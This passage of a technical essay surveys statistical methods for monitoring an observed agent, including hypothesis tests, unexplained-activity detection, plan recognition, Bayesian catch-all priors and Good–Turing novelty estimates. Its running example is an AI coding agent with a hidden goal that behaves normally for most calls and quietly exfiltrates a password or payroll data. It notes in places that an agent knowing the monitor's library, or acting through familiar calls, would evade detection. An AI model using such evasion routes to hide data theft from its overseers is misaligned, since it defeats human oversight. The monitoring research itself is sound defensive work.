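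The procedure takes little computing time. With 20 actions, 100 comparison sequences and all three scores, each step took less than 10 milliseconds on a computer from around 2014, even when the algorithm refitted the curve. For a language-model agent, the computing time would depend mostly on the behaviour model that supplies the probabilities.

### Results on simulated agents

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each. Each agent's behaviour was a sequence of random probability distributions, one for each step. The observer's hypothesis was correct in half the interactions and was a different random behaviour in the other half. They repeated this with 2, 10 and 20 possible actions. They rejected a hypothesis whenever the p-value was below 0.01, and measured accuracy as the share of steps at which the decision was right.

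For most combinations of scores, accuracy was close to 100%, and having more actions did not reduce it. The exception was the frequency score used alone, which rarely rejected a false hypothesis because over thousands of steps both the agent's actions and the predictions averaged out to the same even spread. Adding either of the other scores solved this, although the frequency and distance scores together needed much more evidence when there were many actions. Fifty comparison sequences were enough, and even with ten the average accuracy was 90%.

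These conditions were easier than an observer of AI agents could expect. The false hypotheses were wrong at practically every step, while an agent with a hidden purpose may behave normally for 24 calls out of 25. Accuracy over 10,000 steps is also weak evidence of accuracy over the first 25. Finally, the true hypotheses were exactly correct, which no model fitted to a log will ever be. Given enough data, a good test rejects even a useful model if it is slightly wrong. Albrecht and Stone suspect that correctness is too strict a standard and that an observer may need a looser one, such as whether the model is good enough for the task.

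### Behaviour that nothing triggers

In the second set of experiments, agents that react to each other played 78 simple two-player games, with two actions per player and 10 interactions per game. Some agents used rules to follow or punish the other player's moves, while others used evolved decision trees or evolved neural networks. The test generally did not reject correct hypotheses, but its results on false ones were mixed, whichever scores it used.

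Each branch of a decision tree depends on what the other player did earlier. If the other player never makes a certain move, the agent never uses the branch that responds to it. A hypothesis that is wrong only about that branch predicts everything else perfectly, so no test of the observed actions can expose the mistake.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy then made the observing player act at random so that it would trigger more of the other agent's responses. Accuracy improved significantly, most of all for the decision trees, but stayed relatively low for the neural networks. Random moves may not have probed the networks well enough, and some pairs of networks were formally different but had almost identical action probabilities.

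Suppose the coding agent behaves like any other until it finds a password, and then sends the password to a stranger. If none of the 400 logged trajectories contained a password, a model of ordinary coding work will pass every test on that log. The observer only reads the log and doesn't choose what the agent encounters. An observer with more control could leave a fake password in the code and see what the agent does, which would be a more focused probe than random moves.

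Albrecht and Stone warn that probing an agent can change its behaviour in unintended ways, and that nobody knows beforehand how much harm it might do in the long term. Existing methods choose probes by looking ahead over possible interactions, and the computation this requires grows exponentially. For a system as varied as a coding agent, people would probably have to choose the probes by hand, so the tests would cover only the triggers someone had thought of.

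### Testing a whole list of models

An observer with several behaviour models can test each one and raise an alarm only if all of them fail. Adding models then doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm. If one of the models is correct, an alarm requires the test to reject that model, which happens at most 1% of the time at a true 1% level. Testing again after every action does increase this chance, so the choice of threshold must account for repeated testing. Adding models also leads to more misses, because some wrong model is more likely to pass.

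Alternatively, the observer can merge the list into one model. Albrecht and colleagues weight each model's prediction by its current posterior probability:

P(action | history) = Σ P(model | history) × P(action | history, model)

The observer then tests this mixture as a single hypothesis. For the payroll call, with three equally probable goals that gave it 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the mixture's probability is 0.0004. The posterior weights each goal, and the significance test checks whether the mixture as a whole predicts the agent's actions. This keeps goal recognition's ability to rank the known goals and adds a way to detect when none of them fits.

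Neither kind of rejection shows which part of a trajectory is strange. Albrecht and Stone add that such tests do not reveal why a model is wrong or how to revise it.

### Unexplained activities

A line of research that began with surveillance video aims to find the strange part of observed behaviour. In *Finding "Unexplained" Activities in Video*, Albanese, Molinaro and colleagues (2011) assume that the observer has models of some known activities, which may be normal, suspicious or a mix of the two. They look for video segments that none of these models explains.

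Albanese and colleagues model each activity as a graph of actions, in which every arrow has a probability and a time limit. In their example, a deposit at a cash machine begins when a person appears and inserts a card. The person then inserts cash or cheques, with a probability of 50% each, and goes on to take a receipt or withdraw the card. The sequence "person appears, inserts card, inserts cash, withdraws card" has a probability of 0.35. Because longer activities would otherwise look less probable than short ones, they divide this by the probability of the most probable route through the graph, 0.4, to get 0.875. They treat the result as the probability that a deposit took place.

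An action can belong to only one activity, so one person inserting one card cannot be part of two deposits. The method therefore considers "possible worlds", which are sets of activities that don't overlap. One world is always empty, meaning that no activity on the list happened. If the video contains a single possible deposit with a probability of 0.6, the empty world has a probability of 0.4.

When several activities compete, their probabilities may not determine the probability of each world exactly. In one of the paper's examples, three candidate activities have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. After weighting for conflicts, the probability that none of them happened can be anything from 0.4 to 0.5. The algorithm computes the lower and upper bounds, and the user chooses whether to use the minimum, the maximum or a value in between.

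A segment is *totally unexplained* in a world if none of its actions belongs to a known activity, and *partially unexplained* if at least one does not. The probability of either is the total probability of the worlds in which it holds. The user sets a threshold for this probability and a minimum segment length. For totally unexplained segments, the algorithm returns the longest that meet both requirements, because any part of such a segment is at least as likely to be totally unexplained. For partially unexplained segments, it returns the shortest, because adding actions never lowers the probability that at least one is unexplained.

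Albanese and colleagues tested this on a video assembled from staged scenes in which people exchange packages, drop objects and pick them up. Human annotators saw diagrams of the known activities and marked the segments that these did not explain. A segment found by the algorithm counted as correct if it overlapped with a marked one by at least 75%. At a threshold of 0.6, precision was 70% and recall 69% for totally unexplained segments, and 67% and 72% for partially unexplained ones. About three in ten alarms were therefore wrong, but the results are respectable for a task on which people would probably disagree too. This threshold worked best on this video, so the figures for new footage might be lower.

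In a follow-up, *Discovering the top-k unexplained sequences in time-stamped observation data* (2014), Albanese and colleagues rank the segments and return the k least explained. They tested the method on video and computer-security data and report good speed and accuracy. A ranking suits an analyst who has time for ten cases a day, but a pure ranking returns ten cases even when nothing new has happened. The related *Recognizing Unexplained Behavior in Network Traffic* applies the idea to computer networks. It argues that intrusion detectors, and the programs that combine their alerts into attack scenarios, cannot measure how well their models explain the observed traffic.

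This method suits action logs because the tool calls are already labelled, so the observer needs no image recognition. One known activity for the coding agent might be "search the code, open a file, edit it, run the tests". If the agent opens a folder and then uploads it somewhere, the upload belongs to no known activity, and the segment is at least partially unexplained. The method's weakness is that it assigns an activity a probability of 1 whenever the observed actions follow the most probable route through it and nothing else competes to explain them. Someone who empties an account with a stolen card follows the ordinary routine for a withdrawal, so a model of withdrawals would explain the theft completely.

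### Suspicious plans and anomalous plans

Albanese and colleagues leave open whether the list should contain normal activities or hostile ones. In *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka argue that this choice changes the task. To recognise suspicious plans, the observer needs a library of hostile plans and looks for the preferred explanation of the actions. Recognising anomalous plans requires a library of normal plans, and the observer only checks whether the actions match any of them, so the ranking of the matching plans is irrelevant.

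Each approach requires a complete library, either of hostile plans or of normal behaviour. Hostile plans can be easy to describe, as with a fight between a few people. But examples of attacks on airports are scarce and nobody can list every way to prepare one, so a library of normal behaviour is more practical there. Such a library is less helpful when the observer must decide what to do next. A close match with a hostile plan is a reason for confidence, but there is no accepted way to measure how badly a sequence fails to match a library. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's p-value is one candidate if the observer has a probabilistic model of normal behaviour and not just a list.

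Their system combines the two. A fast recogniser that doesn't use probabilities compares the actions with the library and reports an anomaly if nothing matches. Otherwise, a second program ranks the matching plans by expected harm to the observer, which is the probability of each plan multiplied by the harm it would do. This ranking is meant to catch hostile plans that are too rare ever to be the most probable explanation. In their airport example, a camera shows a passenger bending down. The probability is 0.6 that she is picking something up and 0.4 that she is leaving something behind. The example assigns a harm of 10 to leaving an article and 0 to picking one up, so the expected harms are 4 and 0, and the system keeps track of the less probable explanation.

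Using expected cost would also change the decision about the payroll call. With the invented numbers from the discussion of goal generators, "collect staff records" has a posterior probability of only about 1 in 4,000 after that call. If a leak of staff records would cost 10,000 times as much as a quick check on the agent, the expected cost of ignoring the call is 2.5 times the cost of checking. But this calculation is possible only because someone has put "collect staff records" on the list of possible goals.

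Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka tested the anomaly recogniser on people's movements. They made 100 noisy copies of each of three recorded walks and built the library from copies of one walk, stored as routes through a grid of 55 cm squares. A tolerance setting made neighbouring squares overlap, so that small deviations still matched. On a walk that curved away from the normal route, precision and recall were both perfect at tolerances between 11 and 15 cm. However, at tolerances up to about 12 cm, the alarm typically came before the person had left the normal route, so some of the perfect scores counted premature alarms as correct. Timing was best at 16 cm, where the recogniser detected 1% of walkers too early and 1% too late.

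The recogniser raised false alarms on about 2.4% of 164 real tracks of normal behaviour from a commercial camera system. It also detected a person who turned back and another who stood still for a long time, but one example of each is too few to estimate how often it would miss such behaviour.

The word "keyhole" in the title refers to the assumption that the observed agent doesn't know or doesn't care that someone is watching. An agent that knew the library of normal plans could avoid detection by choosing actions that fit it.

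### What a rejection is worth

The standard objection to significance tests applies here. A p-value is the probability of actions at least this extreme if the model is correct. The observer wants the probability that the model is correct given the actions, which can be very different. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 trajectories comes from a process that the model doesn't describe, and that the test rejects the model for 90% of these and for 1% of the others. Among 100,000 trajectories, the test will make 90 correct rejections and 999 false ones. The probability that the model is wrong about a rejected trajectory is therefore about 8%, so a p-value below 0.01 doesn't mean 99% certainty that the model is wrong.

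Albrecht and Ramamoorthy acknowledge the long debate over p-values. They treat a p-value as one piece of evidence to combine with others, a view that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, and present their test as a possible part of "a larger machinery". This is reasonable for a test that an agent can run in milliseconds and follow up with further checks. After a rejection, the observer of the coding agent could ask the owner about the task, or check whether the company's code has a salary script that needs repair. But this doesn't settle how much weight a rejection should have relative to the other evidence. That depends on how often agents do things that no model on the list describes, and on how probable the observed actions would be in those cases. The observer has to estimate both separately, because a p-value contains neither.

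## The catch-all hypothesis: its prior and its likelihood

A p-value leaves out the catch-all hypothesis's prior and likelihood. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* defines the catch-all as the hypothesis that all available theories are false. This definition follows the philosopher Abner Shimony, who made the catch-all part of a theory of scientific reasoning in 1970. The statistician Leonard Savage had already proposed the idea in a discussion published in 1962, as Sterkenburg and de Heide note in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021).

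### Bayes' rule with "something else" on the list

Let ε be the prior of the catch-all, and let x be the probability of the observed action if the catch-all is true. The listed goals share the remaining 1 − ε. Bayes' rule then gives

P(catch-all | action) = ε × x ÷ [ε × x + (1 − ε) × L]

where L is the average likelihood of the listed goals, weighted by their relative probabilities, which is 0.0004 for the payroll call. The listed goals determine L but neither ε nor x, and the result depends heavily on both:

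| Prior ε | Likelihood x | Posterior after the payroll call | Posterior after a second call with the same probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/20 | 56% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 11% | 43% |
| 0.001 | 1/20 | 11% | 88% |

After one call, dividing the catch-all's prior ε by ten has almost the same effect as dividing its per-call likelihood x by ten. After two calls the effects differ greatly, because Bayes' rule uses the prior once but the likelihood once per call. More evidence therefore gradually corrects a bad guess at ε, while the error from a bad guess at x grows with every call.

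Adding the catch-all does not change the relative probabilities of the listed goals. "Fix the failing tests" is still ten times as probable as either of the other two. But if the catch-all has a probability of 56%, the probability of "fix the failing tests" falls from 83% to 37%.

### Where the likelihood could come from

Unlike a goal such as "upgrade a library", "none of the above" doesn't suggest which calls to expect, so the observer has to get x from another source. The table compares several sources, using ε = 0.01 throughout and invented values where the running example has none.

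| Source of x | Probability of the payroll call | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 20 types of call | 0.05 | 56% |
| Uniform over 10,000 combinations of type and target | 0.0001 | 0.25% |
| Reference model of agents in general | 0.0002 | 0.5% |
| Mixture of 100 further goals | 0.005 | 11% |
| Average of the listed goals | 0.0004 | 1% |
| Any value from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 96% |

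A uniform likelihood is the simplest choice and needs no data. But the 56% mixes two levels of description, because 0.05 is the probability of a type of call, while the 0.001 under "fix the failing tests" is the probability of a call on this particular folder. If both numbers refer to the type alone, the listed goals give the call a probability of about 0.25 when they match the log, and the catch-all's probability falls to 0.2%. If both refer to type and target, it falls to 0.25%. To justify 0.05 for this folder, the observer would have to believe that agents with unlisted goals are especially interested in payroll data.

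If the counting is consistent, an observer who uses a uniform likelihood will flag calls that are less probable under the listed goals than under a uniform choice among call types, including branch deletions made for any reason. The observer will miss an agent that pursues an unlisted goal through common calls. Each ordinary file opening is five times as probable under the listed goals (0.25) as under a uniform choice (0.05), so ten of them reduce the odds of the catch-all by a factor of about ten million, which one suspicious call could not offset. The observer should therefore restart the calculation regularly or apply it only to recent calls.

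The observer could instead fit a broad reference model to the calls of many agents with different owners and tasks. In the table, such agents open payroll data in one call out of 5,000. This source flags calls that are normal for agents elsewhere but odd for this one, such as a coding agent that sends marketing emails. It overlooks anything that is rare everywhere, which may include the worst misuse. (Some detectors use the ratio between a model of normal behaviour and such a background model directly as their score.)

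To build a mixture of goals, the observer writes down many further goals and averages their likelihoods. In the table, the call has a probability of 0.1 under five of the 100 extra goals, such as running the payroll or collecting staff records, and practically zero under the others. The mixture can flag a theft that someone has thought of, but it is just a longer list of goals. The result also depends on how many irrelevant goals the observer adds. If there are 1,000 extra goals and only the same five predict the call, x falls to 0.0005 and the posterior to 1.2%.

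Setting the catch-all's likelihood to the average over the listed goals is useless for detection, though it looks neutral. If x always equals L, the posterior always equals the prior, so no action can make the catch-all more probable. In *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, a thesis on how Bayesians should respond to new possibilities, Romanovskiy (2022) rejects this proposal for a different reason, which is that new theories can give the evidence a very different probability than the old ones did. For example, special relativity made it certain that light has the same speed for all observers in uniform motion, which no average over earlier theories would have done.

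Finally, the observer can admit ignorance and use a range. Since x cannot exceed 1, the posterior cannot exceed

ε ÷ [ε + (1 − ε) × L]

This upper bound is 96% for the payroll call but only 4% for a call that has a probability of 0.25 under the listed goals. An observer who acts on the upper bound will miss little, but will also raise an alarm at almost every call described in fine detail, because L is tiny for all of them. A narrower range for x is more useful, but the observer must justify its endpoints. If x is between 0.0002 and 0.005, the probability of the catch-all after the payroll call is between 0.5% and 11%, which may be enough for a quick check but not for stopping the agent.

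The catch-all's likelihood is sometimes easy to measure. In an example Romanovskiy borrows from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, the hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant and the evidence is a positive test. The catch-all is that she isn't pregnant, and its likelihood is the test's false-positive rate, which researchers can measure on women who aren't pregnant. An observer of AI agents could measure the catch-all's likelihood this way only with a representative sample of agents whose goals are missing from the list.

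### Barnard against Savage and Lindley

Statisticians argued about these two numbers in the 1962 discussion, part of which the philosopher Deborah Mayo reprints in *G.A. Barnard*. George Barnard began by arguing against assigning probabilities to hypotheses. These probabilities add up to 1 only if they cover every hypothesis that might explain the data. Nobody can list them all, so a statistician has to leave room for hypotheses nobody has thought of, and then no longer knows what the listed probabilities add up to. Barnard concluded that probability has no advantage over likelihood, which can compare two hypotheses without that total.

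Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data under "something else" would be vague, but thought that the prior probability of "something else" was usually very small. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Californium might not have a melting point, for instance because it turns directly from a solid into a gas. But if we assume that it has one, we can use a measurement to calculate probabilities for its possible values, without a prior or a likelihood for the possibility that it has none.

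Barnard was not satisfied. He asked what the probability is that a penny comes up heads given "something else", since a hypothesis has to be well defined before anyone can compute the probability of data from it. He also did not think that probabilities conditional on an incomplete list of hypotheses were enough for practical purposes.

Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, called this a red herring. He argued that a posterior only describes how probable the suggested hypotheses are if there are no others. If somebody thinks of a new one, the statistician adds it. Maurice Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis would then have a prior of zero one day and more than zero the next. Lindley answered that its prior had been ε all along. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1, even though the letter suggests a small number.

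Barnard's main objection was that posteriors from different lists of alternatives are not comparable. Suppose one experiment gives a probability of one third that a penny is fair, and another experiment, with a different list, gives one third for a different penny. Barnard saw no reason to act the same way in both cases. Lindley said that a third means a third, and that he would bet at 2 to 1 on either. Barnard answered that this would be right only if you knew that the condition was true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, and Barnard replied that this was not what they were aiming at.

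Lindley's conditional probabilities are enough to compare hypotheses on the list. But a bet conditional on the list containing the truth is called off if the truth is something else. Judging whether the truth is off the list requires the odds of a hypothesis against what Barnard called "the rest of the universe". He conceded that likelihood can't supply these odds, and claimed only that probability can't either unless the list is complete.

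### Why a tiny prior is not enough

Savage's reply depended on "something else" being improbable. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows that improbability is not a sufficient reason to leave it out. In the paper's example, someone has filled an urn with 10¹⁵ balls according to one of 26 theories, named A to Z. They chose the theory by flipping a coin until it landed heads, so theory A has a prior of about 1/2, theory B about 1/4, and theory Z only about 1 in 67 million. Under theory A, every ball is labeled "A" except one, which is labeled "Z". Theories B to Y follow the same pattern with their own letters. Under theory Z, every ball is labeled "Z".

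Now someone draws a ball labelled "Z". If the calculation leaves out the least probable theories, including Z, the probability of theory A stays at about 1/2, because the draw was equally improbable under all the theories that remain. If the calculation includes theory Z, the probability of theory A falls to about 3 in 100 million. (The paper gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

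According to Fitelson and Thomason, one can ignore improbable theories only if at least one theory in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable, or if all the ignored theories make it improbable. They suspect that neither condition holds in many episodes in the history of science. Neither holds for the payroll call, since no listed goal gives it a probability above 0.001 and it is easy to think of unlisted goals that would make it probable.

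### Unconceived alternatives

The prior may not be tiny anyway. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly overlooked theories that their successors preferred, and that today's fundamental theories therefore probably have unconceived alternatives that are at least as plausible. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that, if he is right, the catch-all should be at least as probable as the best available theory. The best theory's probability then can't rise above about 1/2, even if scientists rule out every other available theory. They also can't easily collect evidence against the catch-all, because nobody knows what the missing theories predict.

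The paper questions Stanford's premise, arguing that his historical cases show only that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when these exist, not that such alternatives probably exist in a given field now. Evidence that a field has no plausible alternatives left to find might take generations to arrive. Until then, the paper tentatively allows scientists a wide range of priors for the catch-all. This position is sensible for science, but it gives little help to someone who has to choose a single prior.

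Romanovskiy examines several ways to choose a prior for the catch-all. Scientists often judge a new theory by virtues such as simplicity and scope, but they can't judge the simplicity of a theory whose content they don't know. Another approach treats a probability as a willingness to bet, since people can bet on whether the next theory in a field will be true. Romanovskiy replies that a reasonable person might refuse every bet on the seventh theory from now. Past revolutions may justify a high prior in fundamental physics, but it is unclear what they imply about the origin of syphilis, a disease that researchers otherwise understand well. He concludes that a general method should not require a definite prior or likelihood for the catch-all.

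The likelihood is also unstable. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, points out that when someone thinks of a serious rival that also predicts the evidence, the probability of the evidence given that the original theory is false rises, and support for the original theory falls, even without a new observation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called this likelihood "utterly intractable" because estimating it would require predicting the future of science. He proposed comparing only the theories people have thought of. Rowbottom objects that doing better than the known rivals has no obvious connection with being close to the truth, which is essentially Barnard's complaint about conditional probabilities.

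In 1992, John Earman raised two further worries about "shaving off", his term for taking each new theory's prior from the probability assigned to the catch-all. The first is that the catch-all's probability runs low, so later theories start with too little to have a chance. The second is that shaving off leaves the old theories' probabilities unchanged, whereas a scientific revolution can reduce them drastically. As Romanovskiy recounts, Earman's example was special relativity, which made the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham less credible.

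### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, accept that the catch-all has no definite prior or likelihood and build a version of Bayesianism that works without them. They represent each hypothesis as an assignment of probabilities to all possible evidence. The catch-all is then the set of all assignments that don't belong to a listed theory. They put no weights on the members of this set, so the catch-all has a range of likelihoods instead of a single average. Its prior is an unspecified number τ strictly between 0 and 1.

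The posterior of any listed hypothesis now contains unknown quantities, but the ratio between two listed hypotheses doesn't, because the unknowns cancel. As long as the list stays the same, the Bayesian can therefore reason as usual, on the assumption that the truth is on the list. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, the procedure is as follows:

1. Split τ into a prior p for the new hypothesis and a remainder, τ − p, for the new catch-all.
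2. Multiply the old hypotheses' priors within the list by the same factor, 1 − p ÷ (1 − τ + p), which makes room for the new one and keeps their ratios.
3. Work out how probable the new hypothesis makes the evidence already collected, and apply Bayes' rule to the longer list.

In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. With equal priors, the careless kitchen is more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But five positive results are surprising even for a careless kitchen, so the inspector considers a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always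 give a positive result. Under this hypothesis, five positives are certain. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if their prior were a thousandth of the careless kitchen's, they would still be about three times as probable. Adding the third hypothesis doesn't change the relative probability of the two kitchens, and the inspector can make this comparison without testing another dish.

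Wenmackers and Romeijn answer Earman's worry about the reservoir by never fixing the value of τ, so it can't run out. They also argue that their rule captures the loss of support for old theories, whose posteriors within the list fall when a strong rival joins it. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that an indefinite τ places no limit on the prior that a new hypothesis can get, and that giving τ a definite value brings back Earman's worry, as Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge.

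Ratios among listed hypotheses never show that the list is incomplete, which is a bigger drawback for someone who has to raise alarms. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the decision to look for a new hypothesis outside their model. They note that people typically look for one when the evidence is very improbable under every hypothesis they have, and suggest that a statistical test could trigger the search. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's significance test could play that role for an observer of agents. The rule also assumes that the possible observations stay the same, so it doesn't cover an agent that acquires a 21st type of tool call.

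### Adding a goal after an alarm

Suppose the observer of the coding agent sets τ at 0.01, raises an alarm at the payroll call, and then discovers that the company's code includes a script that computes salaries. The observer adds "repair the salary script" to the list with a prior of 0.001, which leaves 0.009 for the catch-all, and estimates that an agent with this goal would open the payroll folder with probability 0.1.

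| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the payroll call | Posterior within the old list | Posterior within the new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the failing tests | 0.33 | 0.001 | 83% | 67% |
| Upgrade a library | 0.33 | 0.0001 | 8% | 7% |
| Rewrite the documentation | 0.33 | 0.0001 | 8% | 7% |
| Repair the salary script | 0.001 | 0.1 | not listed | 20% |

"Fix the failing tests" is still ten times as probable as either of the other two old goals. The observer can also use the new goal to correct the estimate of x, the catch-all's likelihood. The old catch-all included "repair the salary script", which alone contributes 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 to the product of the catch-all's prior and likelihood. Since the prior was 0.01, x must have been at least 0.01, so the earlier value of 0.005 was at most half the correct one. Each goal that an observer works out after an alarm raises this minimum, so past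 investigations help to estimate x.

Like a goal generator, the observer may invent a goal to fit the call. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that such a hypothesis can gain a substantial posterior from a small prior. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and after ten flips someone proposes a hypothesis that makes the observed sequence certain. A prior of 1 in 200 is typically enough to give this false hypothesis a posterior above 10%. If people keep proposing such hypotheses, the Bayesian's predictions may never settle on the true probabilities, even if the true hypothesis is already on the list.

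As a remedy, they set a new hypothesis's likelihood for past data equal to the probability that the Bayesian had given those data, so that only later observations can support it. "Repair the salary script" would then start at 0.1% instead of 20%. If the agent next opens the salary script, a call with probability 0.2 under the new goal and 0.001 under each old one, the probability of the new goal rises to 17%. Under Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule it would already be 98%, which the more cautious method reaches after one more such call.

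That delay usually does little harm, but it matters if the agent's next call could do irreversible damage. The cautious method would also make the food inspector order more dishes, although contaminated strips are an obvious explanation she could have thought of beforehand. It seems reasonable to count the old evidence when the observer has independent support for the new goal, such as a salary script that really exists, and to ignore that evidence when the only support is that the goal fits the call.

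The observer can add "collect staff records" by the same rule. With its earlier prior of one in a million and the same likelihood of 0.1, it is 1,000 times less probable than "repair the salary script", both before and after the payroll call. Only a call that is more likely under one goal than the other, such as uploading the folder to an outside server, can change that ratio.

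## Calibrating the probability of something never seen

The catch-all's prior, ε, has been a guess so far. The usual way to check a probability is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 30% is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of 100 such days. An observer can't check ε this way because the catch-all class has no examples to count.

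The observer can fairly easily estimate the chance that the agent's next call will be of a type that isn't in the log, and can check the estimate against every later call. It is much harder to estimate or check the chance that a call the agent has already made belongs to the residual class, the "none of the known kinds" label in a classifier. The payroll call, for example, is certainly new, but it may still belong to a familiar kind of work.

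### Counting the types that appear once

None of the 20 types of tool call in the running example appears only once. Suppose the observer divides calls more finely, by type and top-level folder, and treats each combination as a type of its own. Suppose also that 12 of these finer types appear exactly once in the 10,000 calls. The chance that the next call is of an unseen type follows in three steps:

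1. Take one call out of the log and check whether its type occurs among the other 9,999. If it doesn't, that call would have been new to someone who had seen only the others.
2. Do the same for every call. A call has no match only if its type appears exactly once, so this happens 12 times.
3. Assume that the next call resembles the logged ones. Its chance of being new is then about 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0012.

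This is the Good–Turing estimate of the "missing mass", the total probability of everything unseen. Alan Turing devised it while breaking the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) recounts that Turing had a simple justification for it, which Good later forgot. The derivation above follows *Next-token functional estimation* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2026), which treats the estimate as a case of leaving out one observation at a time.

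The estimate is slightly too high on average because step 1 leaves a log of 9,999 calls, which has a slightly larger expected missing mass than the full 10,000. A type with probability p contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected share of calls without a match, but only p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass of the full log. The bias is at most 1/n, or 0.0001 here.

Chance is a bigger source of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound that holds for independent calls from any distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is off by no more than

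1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ n)

For 10,000 calls and 95% confidence, this is about 0.051, or 42 times the estimate. The observer could conclude only that the missing mass is below about 5%.

A bound for every distribution has to allow for very unfavourable ones. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, get close to the worst case with about 11,700 equally common types, which is nothing like a coding agent's log. Chang and colleagues use the counts in the log instead. If M₁ types appear once and M₂ types appear twice, one of their 95% intervals is

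M₁/n ± 1.96 × √(M₁ + 2M₂) ÷ n

With 7 types that appear twice, this interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.0022. That is accurate enough to plan for a handful of new types in the next 10,000 calls, but the upper end is about 11 times the lower. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution, so more data only partly solves this problem.

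The estimate also removes the infinite scores that raw frequencies give to unseen actions. But 0.0012 is the total probability of all unseen types, and the observer still has to divide it among them. If there are 120 unseen combinations of type and folder and each gets an equal share, opening the payroll folder has a probability of 0.00001 and a score of 11.5. The equal split is an assumption, because the counts contain nothing that distinguishes the payroll folder from a folder of holiday photos.

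### The Dirichlet-process rule

A common Bayesian alternative starts from a parameter, α, which controls how readily new types appear. After n calls, the next call is new with probability

α ÷ (α + n)

and repeats a type that has appeared k times with probability k ÷ (α + n). Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this rule as their main example in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*. With α = 2 and 10,000 calls, the probability of a new type is about 0.0002, a sixth of the Good–Turing estimate.

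The two estimates disagree because the Dirichlet-process rule depends only on α and the length of the log, while Good–Turing depends on how many types appear once. If α is 2, a long log should contain about two types that appear once. This log contains 12, and a count that high would occur in only about 1 of 700,000 logs if α were 2. The observer should therefore change α rather than average the two estimates. With α = 12, the Dirichlet-process rule gives 0.0012, the same as Good–Turing.

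However, α = 12 also implies that the log contains about 81 types in total. If the real number is very different, a single parameter can't fit both counts. The Pitman–Yor process adds a second parameter, d, and gives a new type the probability (α + d × K) ÷ (α + n), where K is the number of types so far. With α = 2, d = 0.1 and 100 types, that probability is again 0.0012. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) proves that, for large samples, Bayesian estimates from this two-parameter model agree with a smoothed version of Good–Turing. *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman--Yor Process* (2026) instead uses the Good–Turing estimate to help choose the model's parameters.

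The Bayesian (Dirichlet-process) rule gives more sensible estimates when the log is very short. After one call, Good–Turing gives a 100% chance that the next call will be new, and after two identical calls it gives 0%. With α = 2, the Bayesian rule gives 67% and 50%.

### How finely to divide the calls

The Good–Turing estimate changes greatly with the level of description. The counts below are invented, apart from the zero in the first row:

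| What counts as one type | Types that appear once | Chance that the next call is new | Is the payroll call new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of tool call | 0 | 0 | No |
| Type and top-level folder | 12 | 0.0012 | Yes |
| Type and exact target | 1,500 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Full text of the call | 6,000 | 0.6 | Yes |

A 21st type of call could still occur, despite the zero in the first row. For small counts, Chang and colleagues offer a different interval, which here runs from 0 to about 0.0004.

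Each row also limits how much the observer can learn from a call being new. A call that is new by type and folder has a probability of 0.0012 under the process that produced the log and at most 1 under any other process, so the novelty of the payroll call can multiply the odds of another process by at most 1 ÷ 0.0012, or about 830. The limit is a factor of 7 for exact targets and 1.7 for the full text, where novelty is almost worthless as evidence. A coarser description makes novelty more informative when it occurs, but it also hides more of the differences between calls.

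Software testers face the same choice. Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs, and *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of program behaviour that an input can trigger as a species to discover. If no input has exposed an error so far, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), because a first error would itself be a new species. The bound applies to an agent's calls only if every harmful call would count as a new type, so it would fail if an agent copied source files to a stranger through familiar calls. *Assurances in Software Testing* also points out that one input can belong to several species, and a call can likewise belong to several types.

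### Exchangeability

These estimates assume that the calls are exchangeable, meaning that the logged calls and the next one would have been equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Calls that follow the Dirichlet-process rule are also exchangeable, but they aren't independent, since a type that has appeared often is more likely to appear again.

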